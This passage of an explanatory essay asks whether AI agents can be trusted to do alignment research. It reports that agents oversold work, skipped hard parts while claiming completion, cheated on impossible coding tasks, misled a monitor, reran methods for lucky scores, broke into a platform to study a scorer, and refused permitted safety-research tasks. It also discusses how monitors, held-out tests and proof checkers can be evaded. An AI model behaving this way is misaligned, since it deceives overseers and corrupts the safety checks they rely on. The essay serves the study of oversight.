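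According to Christiano, Yudkowsky thinks nobody should rely on corrigibility unless it is simple enough for people to formalise and check, because an AI might seem corrigible while it is less capable than humans, then reconsider the principle once it is more intelligent and do something extreme. Christiano replies that corrigibility would shape how the AI reasons, rather than being an explicit principle that it could reconsider.

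Gillen argues against the idea with an engineering analogy. He asks readers to imagine building a new kind of cargo ship that they can test only on a lake. Testing will soon expose leaks and poor handling, which the builders can fix, but the lake can't produce an ocean storm or ten years of wear. To prepare for those, the builders need a theory of how the ocean differs from the lake. If they fix only what goes wrong on the lake, they will end up with a ship that isn't strong enough for the ocean.

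For AI, his equivalent of the storm is the point at which a system has helped run ten large research projects, designed improvements to itself and thought hard about why it acts as it does. He thinks developers can't predict how these changes will affect its aims. If a model misbehaves in testing, the easiest remedy is to train it on examples of the bad behaviour, which may remove the cause or just teach the model to pass the test. A corrigible AI would want to warn the developers, but it would also be guessing about its future self. Making the changes slowly and testing throughout doesn't reassure him either, because a model that capable could recognise the tests.

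Gillen concludes that this route is nearly certain to fail. He bases this on imagining flaws that no available test would catch and judging how plausible each one is. He admits that a creative person can find too many flaws this way, though he thinks the method can also miss some. A thought experiment like this is a reason for serious doubt, but it can't support near certainty.

His storm also threatens some assistants more than others. An assistant like the one Leike described, which starts each task without memories of the last and doesn't redesign itself, would stay much closer to the conditions in which people tested it. Developers lose that protection if they let agents learn from long projects and improve themselves.

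Experiments could narrow the disagreement. Max Harms argues that developers should make corrigibility an AI's only goal, because other goals give it reasons to resist shutdown. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in October 2025, he said that essentially no empirical work had followed up this idea, and that he knew of no benchmarks or training runs.

### Small tasks, imitators and predictors

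Another approach is to give the assistant fewer aims, or none. Carlsmith notes that scheming requires an AI that makes plans, has long-term goals and understands its own situation. Alignment research may have a long-term goal, but he sees no reason why each AI contributing to it must share that goal. An AI could work on short tasks and care only about finishing them. He also wonders how much an AI that studies the inner workings of models needs to know about the wider world. Keeping it ignorant would be hard, though. He says elsewhere in the essay that frontier models learn about psychology, computer security and the alignment debate from internet text, and that excluding these subjects would require a large change in how developers train them.

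Leike's example of a safe and useful assistant is a program that proves theorems. Its motives hardly matter because a machine can check its proofs, as described earlier. This is the clearest case in which people can establish for themselves a property weaker than full alignment. But the checker can't establish whether the theorem captures what people care about. A valid proof that a model never deceives is worth little if someone has defined "deception" badly.

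When an AI does only small tasks, someone else has to choose them and combine the results. Leike thinks choosing better projects could greatly increase what alignment research achieves, even if nobody automated the rest of it. But he would also be least willing to entrust that choice to a model whose alignment was in doubt. As the small tasks get faster, people spend a larger share of the total time choosing tasks and combining results, so they are more tempted to hand that work over too.

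An imitator would write what a known researcher would have written. If the imitation is good, the developer gets a colleague whose aims and blind spots are familiar. But predicting a researcher's future work also means predicting the future. If a developer asks for a paper that a particular person will publish in 2040, and the model predicts that AI systems will write most papers by then, its most accurate answer could be a paper by an AI, perhaps a misaligned one. The developer can avoid this by asking what the person would write today, but then gets only today's level of insight, faster and in larger amounts. That might be enough for an MVP, if research at the level of the best humans is sufficient.

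Yudkowsky doubts that a good imitation would stay harmless. In a remark that Carlsmith quotes, he compares the AI to an actress playing him and says that nobody could train her to do it successfully without her becoming dangerous, because a mind at that level begins to reflect on itself. Developers also train current research agents by reinforcement learning as well as imitation. Reinforcement learning rewards results, which moves the agents away from what any person would have done.

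The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has proposed a "Scientist AI", which would explain and predict the world without acting in it. One part would generate theories to account for the data, and another would use them to answer questions with probabilities. A developer could ask how likely a new model is to deceive its users, and the system would have no goals of its own that could bias the answer. It might also serve as a guard that estimates the harm an AI agent's next action could do.

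A predictor of this kind has no motive for sabotage, which is an advantage over an agent that merely behaves well. But someone else still has to choose the questions and run the experiments, and if an AI agent does this, the developer needs a reason to trust it. The predictor's probabilities could also be wrong on questions that nobody can settle. Finally, the developer has to know that training produced a predictor. Good answers alone can't show this, because a system that pursued a goal might also predict accurately throughout training if that served the goal.

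### Whether serious research creates a schemer

Some critics think an AI can't do serious science under any of these restrictions. Carlsmith calls their view "if science then scheming". On one version, an AI can't do research at the level of top humans without planning towards long-term goals, fully aware of its situation, and an AI that does this will scheme by default. MIRI's argument about persistence, described earlier, supports the first half of that claim.

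Soares has another version of the argument. In a summary he broadly endorses, good research involves repeatedly asking what one is trying to do and why, and the answers can change one's aims. A person who has always cared about one thing may realise on reflection that they care only about something else. An AI that reflected in the same way might discover aims its developers never intended. Research ability would then itself be a source of misalignment, even in an AI that began its work with good intentions.

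Leike answers that a much weaker system can clearly help with the alignment research he has in mind. If he is right, he says, people will be able to demonstrate this with fairly ordinary AI systems. Carlsmith observes that the critics' view implies strong predictions about which science people can do with AI systems that don't scheme. Agents now carry out research tasks that last hours, and the available evidence suggests they do this without hidden long-term plans. *Reward Hacking* reports that Anthropic saw no sign of unexpected coherent goals in its model Claude Mythos Preview.

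This supports Leike's modest claim about useful help. It doesn't refute Soares, because he means research deep enough to solve the alignment problem, and because a capable schemer would try to leave no signs. But some sceptics' objections don't depend on Soares being right. Carlsmith mentions that Wentworth, for example, is willing to grant that the first transformatively useful AI systems won't be schemers. Wentworth worries instead about research that looks good but isn't.

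### How current models behave as research assistants

In April 2026 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published a detailed account of such research, *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. He writes that AI agents often oversell their work, play down problems, and stop early while claiming to have finished. He once gave Claude Opus 4.5 a small project to reproduce a paper on the "reversal curse", the finding that a language model that learns that A is B may fail to infer that B is A. He had told the model to be thorough, but it often skipped substantial parts and didn't mention this in its output. It tended to skip the harder parts, where a failure would have been easy to see.

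When Greenblatt asked a model directly whether it had completed all the instructions, it typically said at once that it hadn't. He hasn't seen Anthropic's models tell clear, obviously intentional lies. His evidence suggests that these models are fairly honest when questioned but much less forthcoming with bad news when nobody asks. He says he would consider a human colleague who behaved this way pathologically dishonest, though he accepts that the comparison has limits.

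Asking another copy of the model to review the work helps only somewhat. Reviewers often missed cheating unless Greenblatt told them what kind to look for, and occasionally they missed it even then. Runs in which the model cheated achieved less but looked better, so a reviewer's score could be a poor guide to real progress. The models also seemed to him to make little effort on conceptual writing, which no program can check.

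He doesn't interpret any of this as sabotage. He tentatively explains it as the models seeking apparent success, because during training graders rewarded work that looked good on tasks that were hard to grade. METR gave a similar explanation for a much more serious incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. METR judged that the agents did this mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

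Greenblatt's account rests mostly on his own experience with two models, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. He gives agents very hard tasks and leaves them to run for a long time, which he says makes the problems more common and more visible than in ordinary use. But automated alignment research would also consist largely of long, hard, loosely specified tasks, so his experience may be a better guide to it than ordinary use. In the LessWrong discussion of *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a commenter who probably works at an AI company and sometimes calls current models "pretty aligned" disagreed with the essay's tone but with none of its specific claims.

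Developers' own tests show part of the same pattern. The blog post *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card* reproduces results from Anthropic's report on the model's capabilities and risks. Anthropic counted how often several models tried to cheat on the impossible coding tasks mentioned earlier, then repeated the test with an instruction not to cheat.

| Claude model | Tried to cheat by default | Tried to cheat despite the instruction | Fall, in percentage points |
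|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 45% | 12.5% | 32.5 |
| Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20% | 17.5 |
| Opus 4.5 | 45% | 25% | 20 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 27.5% | 12.5 |
| Opus 4.6 | 45% | 37.5% | 7.5 |

Every rate is a multiple of 2.5%, which is consistent with Anthropic having made 40 attempts in each condition. If so, 45% is 18 attempts and 37.5% is 15, and the default rates are too close to rank the models. With the instruction, Opus 4.6 would have cheated in 15 attempts and Opus 4.7 in 5, a difference that is harder to attribute to chance. Opus 4.7 can evidently refrain from cheating much of the time, and does so when asked.

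That is encouraging about obedience, but developers can forbid only the kinds of cheating they foresee. The instruction doesn't always work, either. *Reward Hacking* reports cheating rates on impossible tasks in which the model operates a computer through its screen. The instruction lowered Mythos Preview's rate from 13.3% to 3.8%, but Opus 4.6 cheated more often with the instruction (31.6%) than without it (24.0%).

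In its announcement of the newer model (reproduced in *Anthropic releases Opus 4.7*), Anthropic says that Opus 4.7 finds ways to verify its own outputs before reporting back, and that users can confidently give it their hardest coding work. This may well be true of ordinary coding, where the model can run a program to see if it works. Impossible tasks and GPT-5.5's false claims of completion (described earlier) show what happens when honest work can't succeed. Honest work will sometimes be unable to succeed in alignment research too, because the right answer to a request to show that a model is safe may be that nobody can show it.

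A reliable assistant must also be willing to do the work. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding* reports that Opus 4.7 refused to help with 33% of simulated safety research tasks, compared with 88% for Opus 4.6. A refusal does less damage than a misleading result because developers can easily notice the refusal. The improvement also suggests that they can fix such visible faults quickly.

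Greenblatt expects the same of the more noticeable kinds of overselling. For tasks like his own, he gives about a 70% chance that the behaviour will be greatly reduced within a year, and about a 45% chance that it will virtually disappear. But he thinks it very likely that similar behaviour will persist on tasks where experts disagree and no program can check the answer. He is only somewhat sceptical that commercial pressure will fix the problem there. Companies lose money when an agent's code doesn't run, but they get much less feedback when its reasoning about a successor's motives is shallow.

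*The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* proposes a partial remedy. If a model mainly wants a high score, developers could easily satisfy that desire, giving the model less reason to fake results. The proposal mainly concerns an AI that largely wants to help and can't yet overpower anyone, but whose drive to score well makes its safety work too sloppy to reduce the risk from later models. The essay describes the current situation as somewhat similar. The remedy might make the model try less hard, or leave a more ambitious unwanted goal as its main motive.

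### Which properties are really easier

Building a research assistant for work that people can check is a much smaller project than building an aligned superintelligence. The assistant needs to work on limited tasks, answer direct questions truthfully and accept correction. Current models do these things often enough to be useful, and people can see many of the failures. Developers got this far without solving alignment, so premise 2 is too strong for this kind of work.

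Other properties of a trustworthy research assistant cover fewer subjects than full alignment, but they aren't a smaller problem. The assistant has to reliably point out flaws nobody asked about and judge correctly how much a weak experiment shows, even when no one can tell whether it has done so. Full alignment is hard partly for the same reason. Current models are least reliable in this way on the hardest tasks, which suggests that being able to do research doesn't by itself make a model reliable.

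Corrigibility is one of the easier properties to achieve while the assistant works in conditions close to those it was tested in, but it becomes one of the harder ones once the assistant learns and changes over long projects. A predictor without goals would be safer than an agent, but confirming that a system is such a predictor may require much of the alignment research that the developer wanted it for. An assistant that works unchecked on the central questions of alignment therefore needs something close to alignment within that field, even if nobody would trust it with anything else.

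## Checking the results instead of trusting the researcher

The most direct reply to the regress objection denies premise 1, that relying on an AI's research requires trusting the AI. If people can check a result for themselves, they can rely on it without trusting the AI that produced it.

In *Gödel Test*, for example, Feldman and Karbasi (2025) gave GPT-5 five fairly simple unsolved problems in combinatorial optimization, the mathematics of finding the best option among finitely many, without showing it their own conjectures. GPT-5 failed on two problems and came close on the other three. On one of those three, it derived a different bound from the one they expected. They checked its work and found that its solution was valid and their conjecture was false. They had no special reason to trust GPT-5, but they could learn from its result because they could follow the argument.

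### Judging the work and judging the worker

Carlsmith distinguishes output-focused evaluation, which means judging research by examining the research itself, from process-focused evaluation, which means judging it by what one knows about the person or system that produced it. To find out whether a string theory textbook is accurate, someone could work through the physics, or could look into the professors' reputations and the peer review. The regress objection concerns process-focused evaluation, so it doesn't apply if examining the output is enough.

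Checking the results often isn't enough. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a detective believes Bob's alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent. But those qualities count in Bob's favour only because he probably couldn't invent such a good story. A superintelligent Bob could, so the same alibi from him would be much weaker evidence. Similarly, a manager's code review might catch an employee's honest mistakes but miss bugs that the employee hid on purpose.

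As with the fuel gauge, a pass is weaker evidence if wrong results are also likely to pass. A saboteur can make that more likely by choosing errors that the check will miss. To use invented numbers, suppose a result is as likely to be right as wrong, and right results always pass. If the check misses 1 in 20 honest errors, a pass raises the odds that the result is right to 20 to 1. If a saboteur can get half its errors through, a pass raises them only to 2 to 1. But suppose a different check misses one error in a million, no matter who made it. Even if only 1% of the author's results are right, a pass raises the odds to about 10,000 to 1. To do without trust in the author, developers need a check that stays reliable when the author is trying to beat it.

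Carlsmith also points out that people who review a human colleague's work usually have some process-focused evidence already, because they have good reason to think the colleague is trying to do good research. They may not have that reason with an AI, so a standard of review that works well among colleagues could be too weak for an AI's work.

### Which research people can check

Carlsmith divides research into three kinds according to how people evaluate it. In "number go up" work, people mainly ask whether a measured quantity improved, such as a model's rate of reward hacking. In normal science, they ask whether an experiment was well conducted, how to interpret it and what it predicts. He counts mathematics as normal science because the methods for checking it are strong. The third kind is the conceptual research described earlier, for which people have no experiment or proof by the time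 they need an answer. His standard examples are philosophy and futurism, and in alignment he includes threat models, overall strategies and safety cases.

Research can require great ingenuity and still produce results that people can check. Relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but people could check its mathematics and test its predictions, so it isn't conceptual research in Carlsmith's sense. Answers can also become easier to check over time. Researchers could once only theorise about whether models would deceive the people training them, but now they can test some of those ideas on real models.

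Carlsmith regards a lot of alignment research as normal science. For example, researchers have found that training a model to write insecure code can make it misaligned more generally, and that training a model not to express bad intentions in its written reasoning can hide its reward hacking without removing it. Experimenters on AI have some advantages over biologists and neuroscientists, because they can inspect a model's internals and run experiments at computer speed. Carlsmith is reasonably optimistic about checking this kind of work, because people have evaluated science well in the past. But he concedes that scientific reviewers have rarely had to deal with much deliberate sabotage.

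### What a proof checker guarantees

Formal proof comes closest to a check that nobody can cheat. In Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs, a core program called the kernel accepts a proof only if each step follows by fixed logical rules from what came before. *Mathematical reasoning and the computer* (2025) explains that such proofs are much harder to write than persuasive ones in English because they can't skip anything.

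For a benchmark of open problems, Epoch AI accepts only Lean proofs of a conjecture or its negation, since other ways of verifying answers accept some wrong ones and reject some right ones. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) describes a similar test on 492 open conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences, with evaluation code designed to resist cheating by the models. The models settled 147 of the conjectures on a budget of $50 per attempt. Most of these conjectures have probably had little attention, and their importance is uncertain, so the test isn't strong evidence of mathematical depth. But it shows that people can collect correct results from models without first asking whether the models are aligned.

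Two releases by OpenAI show how much depends on the formal check. In August 2026 the company published ten results, each with a Lean proof, in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. On 6 October it published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. They form 372 families of related results, and OpenAI selected them after giving the model about 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Only about 42% of the main results in this second release had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

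OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and that the other two depended on the same construction. OpenAI also revised 14 others, with changes ranging from repaired proofs to an updated citation. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI found the problems in an internal audit. If an argument with such a sign error were translated faithfully into Lean, the kernel would reject the faulty step.

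When a result has no Lean proof, experts have to read the manuscript, and some manuscripts are hard to read. Roland Bauerschmidt, a mathematician at New York University, called some of them AI slop. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the work to be correct or fixable. He worries about the proofs that lack a Lean check, which are more than half of the total, and expects some of them to contain errors, possibly serious ones. OpenAI had acknowledged in February, in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), that the correctness of research-level proofs is hard to establish without expert review.

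Readers of the October release could therefore use the model's formalized theorems at once, provided that they understood the statements, but they had to wait for experts to read its other results. The withdrawn papers also show the risk of building on unchecked work. If an AI's method for detecting deception had a similar error, every later safety assessment that used the method would inherit it.

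### From a proved theorem to a safe system

Lean's guarantee is conditional, because an author can add their own axioms or use the command "sorry", which makes Lean accept a step without proof. A careful reviewer can have the computer list both, but the computer can't check whether the theorem captures what people care about.

This problem arises even in pure mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, together with a Lean proof. A month later a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the argument in the paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The mismatch is probably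 harmless here, but anyone who trusted the paper's argument because of the Lean check was relying on a check of a different argument.

Formal statements can also be wrong. Lean Reservoir's page for *Formal Conjectures*, a library of conjectures written in Lean, invites contributors to fix "misformalisations", or incorrect translations. A model could prove a mistranslated statement and leave the original question open.

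The validity of a proof doesn't verify other claims people make about it, either. OpenAI had said that the problems it solved in August had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. Experts who read the paper told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent work without properly citing it. Lean couldn't settle that dispute because it checks whether a theorem follows, not whether it is new.

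The gap is much wider for a claim such as "this AI system is safe". To prove it, someone would need a mathematical description of the system, another of the world in which it acts, and a definition of harm in terms of both. Lean could then verify that the system never causes harm in the world as described, but not that the description includes everything important. For example, a correct proof that a model can't send data over a company's network wouldn't rule out the model persuading an employee to carry the data out on a disk.

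A proof of something narrower, such as that the software isolating a model has no flaw of a certain kind, would still be valuable even if an untrusted AI wrote the proof. People would have to decide which flaws to rule out and state them correctly. The Lean library *Tau Ceti* divides the work this way. According to Lean Reservoir, AI systems write everything in the library, while humans direct and review the plans. Alignment researchers could try the same division of labour. But stating what it means for an AI to be honest or harmless is itself conceptual research, so people would still have to do much of the hardest part even with a proof checker.

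### What a rerun can expose

Most empirical alignment research can't be written as a proof, so people have to check it in other ways. The traditional way is replication, in which others repeat the experiment to see whether they get the same result.

Rerunning an experiment can expose invented data, missing steps and luck. Luck matters a great deal when an AI can easily try many ideas. Suppose an agent tests 150 equally good training methods whose scores differ only because of normally distributed noise. The highest score will typically be more than two and a half standard deviations above the methods' true quality. If someone reruns the winning method with fresh randomness, its advantage will probably disappear.

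Outsiders can check much less if they can't get the materials. Retraction Watch reports that a psychology journal retracted a paper on generative AI and confidence at work after its sole author refused to share the data with the editors. In another case, researchers who tested a chatbot that argued people out of conspiracy theories found inconsistencies in their dataset. They say the findings still hold after a reanalysis. A reanalysis can catch calculation errors, but only a new experiment can show whether the effect appears again.

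Developers can check an AI researcher's work more easily than a human's. The AI works on their computers, so they can keep its code, data and logs whether or not it cooperates. They can also rerun its experiments exactly.

But rerunning an experiment won't expose a flaw in its design. The scheming test with the telltale file name would give the same reassuring result in every laboratory that copied it, and the repeated result might even make people more confident in the test. Somebody would have to change the file name to find the flaw, and they would have little reason to do so unless they already suspected a problem. A second copy of the same AI might have the same blind spot, in which case asking it to design a variation may not help.

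### Tests the researcher never sees

Another way to check a result is to use a held-out test, which the researcher doesn't see until the work is done. This can show whether a method improves a model's behaviour or only its scores on the tests the researcher was trying to pass. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) used held-out tests to find out what AI agents could achieve in alignment research. Anthropic published the study, which came out of its fellowship programme, in August 2026.

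The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Their task was to find ways of training small open models to show less of one unwanted behaviour at a time. Chen and colleagues studied ten such behaviours:

- deception, sycophancy, hallucination and concealing uncertainty;
- obeying harmful requests disguised by a "jailbreak", and following instructions hidden in data (prompt injection);
- power seeking, reward hacking, social bias and privacy violations.

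For each behaviour, a team of five agents began with a shared survey of the literature. An agent then proposed a method and described it in a short paper before seeing any result, so that it couldn't change its account afterwards. After an AI monitor approved the code, the agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one processor. A separate program scored the trained model. The agents shared their findings and repeated the process for up to 48 hours.

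Each team worked on three to five benchmarks, which measured the same behaviour in different ways. The score on each benchmark *b* was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

closed(*b*) = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline).

If the original model scored 60% on a benchmark and the trained one scored 80%, the method closed half the gap to 100%. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the shares closed on each benchmark, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would score zero, although its ordinary average would be 60%. The scoring program also disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's performance on tests of knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

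Chen and colleagues tested the leading methods in several ways, some more independent of the search than others.

| Test | How it influenced the search | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scored benchmarks | The agents tried to improve these scores | Scores rose for all ten behaviours |
| Held-out benchmark | The agents never saw it, but it helped the human researchers choose a method for further tests | The top-scoring method beat the untrained model for all ten behaviours |
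| Audits with Petri, a tool that simulates situations meant to provoke bad behaviour | Nobody used it to choose a method | The chosen method did better for almost every behaviour and length of conversation |

The audits matter because a held-out test loses some of its independence once people use it to choose a method. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the audits as the real test of the methods they chose. Those methods also worked on models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large. The methods that agents found when they had only one benchmark to improve didn't generalize.

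In two single runs on sycophancy, the complete system closed 23.3% and 29.4% of the gap, so most of the possible improvement remained. The tests still give developers evidence about whether such a method is worth using, and that evidence doesn't depend on the agents' good faith.

### The comparison with human researchers

To compare the agents with people, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had worked in technical AI safety for an average of two and a half years. Each researcher had written a paper on at least one of the ten behaviours. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The ideas covered seven of the behaviours, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

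Chen and colleagues say the contest was uneven. The human researchers couldn't see how an idea performed and then improve it. The agents' figure was the best of about 150 scored methods, which inflates it as described above. On three of the seven behaviours, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. On the other four, the agents took 8.6 hours on average to beat the best human idea. People who could run their own experiments for two days might have done much better.

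The comparison still gives a reason to use the agents, which cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers were paid $150 an hour. Chen and colleagues suggest that people should choose or build the benchmarks, let agents search for promising methods, and then refine what the agents find. The 30 runs in which agents started from a human idea showed no clear difference from the 30 in which they chose their own direction. All the agents had read the human literature, though, so this doesn't mean that human ideas were useless.

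### The agents that cheated

Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%, and excluded those attempts. In 26 cases an agent resubmitted the same method, hoping for a higher score by chance. In ten it built training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight it tried to mislead the monitor about a forbidden plan. Some attempts involved more than one kind of cheating. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, through a lucky rerun of a method that already worked.

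The 2.4% includes only detected cheating, so it would be a poor estimate of the total if some agents hid their cheating well. Claude Opus 4.8, the model behind the agents, also monitored the code and confirmed the suspected cases, so the agents and the monitor could share a blind spot. Chen and colleagues don't think their agents were trying hard to avoid detection, but they warn that an agent more intent on reward could tamper with the scoring or select only its lucky runs.

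Some safeguards did not require trust in the model. The operating system prevented the agents from accessing the held-out data, and a method that only imitated the scored benchmarks would probably have failed on the hidden one. Other safeguards, such as the monitor and the AI judges that graded free-form answers on some benchmarks, relied on AI judgement. The study therefore supports denying premise 1, because developers can rely on an agent's method while doubting the agent. They still need some confidence in the systems that do the checking.

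### Known failures and unknown ones

The study first appeared as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later version drops "reliably" from the title and adds "well-characterized". Chen and colleagues also replaced a claim that an objective benchmark, rather than a fallible human, decided whether a fix worked with a reference to benchmarks or evaluations chosen in advance. The new wording is more accurate because fallible people choose the benchmarks and decide what counts as a good score.

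The main limit on held-out tests is that they cover only "well-characterized" failures, since people can't write a test for a failure they haven't thought of. Chen and colleagues say that some failures have no benchmark because they are new, or because they seemed too minor in weaker models to be worth measuring. An automated researcher would have no score to improve on these failures. A benchmark can also become a poor guide to behaviour in real use. The study didn't test whether the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

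One experiment came closer to the plan of using each model generation to align the next. Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable than Sonnet 5 and had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 could create training data but not new training methods. It tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one used only about 2,400 examples and brought the model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

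That is an impressive result for so little data, but the evidence is weaker than in the main experiment, because Sonnet 5 was trying to improve the model's behaviour in Petri audits and the 65% comes from a Petri audit. Chen and colleagues did reject solutions that made the model more likely to recognise an evaluation, which could have improved the score without improving the behaviour. They also caution that they measured only the ten failures, so the similar scores don't mean the two versions are about equally aligned overall.

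Tests of this kind will take longer as the failures get harder to observe. The agents could try hundreds of ideas because each training run took only 30 minutes. If a failure appears only after an agent has worked for several days, testing each idea could require many long runs. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment would then improve more slowly than capabilities, for which feedback is easier to get. Time pressure was the main reason to automate alignment research, so slow checks could remove much of the benefit.

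### Research from an AI that may be scheming

If the checks were strong enough, developers could in principle use research from an AI that was actively scheming against them. Carlsmith finds this option frightening and says a developer heading towards it should first look for another plan, such as holding back on capabilities. He would accept it only as a temporary measure, to get research that helps rule out scheming in later systems.

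Carlsmith sets demanding conditions. Developers would have to establish that the AI's work was good and free of sabotage, and prevent the AI from escaping or manipulating people while it worked. They would also need ways to make it do its best, because checking can't reveal good research that the AI withheld. He is more hopeful about getting empirical or formal work from such a system than conceptual work, which people are least able to judge.

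Even when every individual result passes its check, someone still has to combine the results into an overall safety assessment, which is partly conceptual work. People now judge conceptual work mainly by argument, and Carlsmith proposes using automated empirical research to test better ways of evaluating it. Developers could then start with an AI whose results they can check, but this will help with work they can't check directly only if evaluation methods that succeed on questions with known answers also succeed on questions without them.

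## Research that people cannot check unaided

Bowkis and colleagues, using terms from Leike, place research tasks on a scale from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has clear success criteria, and experts agree on whether a result meets them. A fuzzy task, such as deciding what a paper's findings imply, has no such criteria, so reasonable experts may disagree about the result.

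Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. Nobody can write down exactly what makes an image a picture of a bus, but people can recognise one, so they can train and test an AI on the task. Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, on which human judgement is systematically flawed. A developer could reduce random errors by averaging many people's judgements, but if those judgements are biased in the same direction, the average will still be wrong and adding more people will make it look more reliable.

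Alignment research has many of these tasks. Suppose a small model passes every honesty test after a new kind of training. Somebody has to decide what this implies about a much larger model, which might recognise the tests. Or suppose a developer has run 400 experiments on a model, and somebody has to decide whether the experiments cover enough kinds of situation. Running another 400 wouldn't help if they all omitted a situation nobody had thought of. Capabilities researchers face fewer such judgements, because they can usually measure what they want to improve.

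### Errors without a saboteur

Bowkis and colleagues argue that research by AI agents will contain systematic errors that reviewers miss, even if no agent is scheming. One reason is that developers train agents on human approval, so an agent loses reward only for the mistakes that people notice in its research.

Suppose an agent makes 100 mistakes in a body of work and reviewers would notice 80 of them. If training removed exactly those 80, the research would be much better, but the same reviewers could not distinguish it from research without mistakes, because they would not notice the 20 that remained. Worse, training could teach the agent to make its mistakes harder to see, because that can also earn approval.

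Other mistakes are hard to notice because no person would make them, like the test with the telltale file name. Bowkis and colleagues mention a subtler example. Models can sometimes tell from small clues who or what wrote a text, so a model might recognize an AI-written scenario as a test by its style. Human reviewers wouldn't think to check for such clues.

More advanced research may also depend on arguments that people can't follow, because the arguments use unfamiliar concepts or patterns that an AI found in more data than anyone could read. Reviewers will have less time for each paper as agents write more of them. If an agent invents a faulty measure of honesty, the fault will spread to any work that relies on that measure.

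This argument is mostly about the future. Bowkis and colleagues cite errors in current models that people caught, and say many of these are still fairly easy to catch. Nobody knows how many errors reviewers have missed.

Human researchers make systematic errors too, and later work has often corrected them. In the nineteenth century, physicists widely believed, without good evidence, that light travelled through a medium called the aether. They gave up the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905. The delay did little harm. Correction works less well in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test. Alignment researchers also have to rely on indirect tests, and a developer that acts on a mistaken safety assessment may not be able to correct the mistake later.

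Correcting mistakes after the fact can still work for weak models. If a developer wrongly concludes that a coding assistant is honest, users will probably discover the error after only modest harm, and researchers can look for the faulty step in the assessment. But someone must then judge whether the corrected method will work on a far more capable model, and that judgment is also hard to supervise.

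### Two papers by AI agents

An experiment from the summer of 2026 shows what kinds of mistakes agents make in open-ended research. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about how to detect a change in the character of the data given to a model that analyses tables.

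For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 in model credit, and access to the web and rented processors. Researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions. They rejected both, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1.

The agents completed all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and their initial hypotheses resembled those of the human authors. But they dropped good ideas after testing them on small or artificial datasets. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few signals from inside a model and concluded that no such signal could help, an inference its reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called "a huge leap".

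Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking. The agents gave up attractive claims when their results contradicted them, and they supplied code to reproduce every result. So the agents did bad research without appearing to hide anything. In most fields, an agent that looks briefly for something and reports that it doesn't exist wastes some money. If the agent was looking for signs of a hidden objective, the same mistake would make a model seem safe.

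The agents could also consult AI reviewers. One reviewer saw only the finished paper and never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. It raised many of the criticisms the human experts later made, but mixed them with minor complaints. The agents responded by adding caveats, but they needed to redesign the experiments. They also gave too much weight to a more lenient AI reviewing tool. Since both papers were bad, Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether the strict reviewer could recognise good research or would have rejected any paper.

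Two papers are a small sample, and the human reviewers knew that an AI had written them. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol, nearly all the same failures appeared, and they plan to try newer models. But the reviewers had spent months on the question the agent was trying to answer, an advantage that alignment researchers will often lack. When nobody has answered a question yet, people need another way to find flaws in the research.

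### One disputed claim, two methods

Scalable oversight is an attempt to help people check research that they cannot check unaided. Suppose an agent reports that a new model answered 98% of 2,000 questions truthfully, including many on which a lie would have earned a higher score. The agent concludes that the model is honest. A safety reviewer has the report, the code and the logs, but doesn't have time to read all of it and doesn't know where a mistake is likely to be.

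With decomposition, the reviewer and some AI assistants break the claim into smaller questions:

- Do the logs match the figures in the report?
- Did the model know the true answers?
- Would lying really have earned a higher score?
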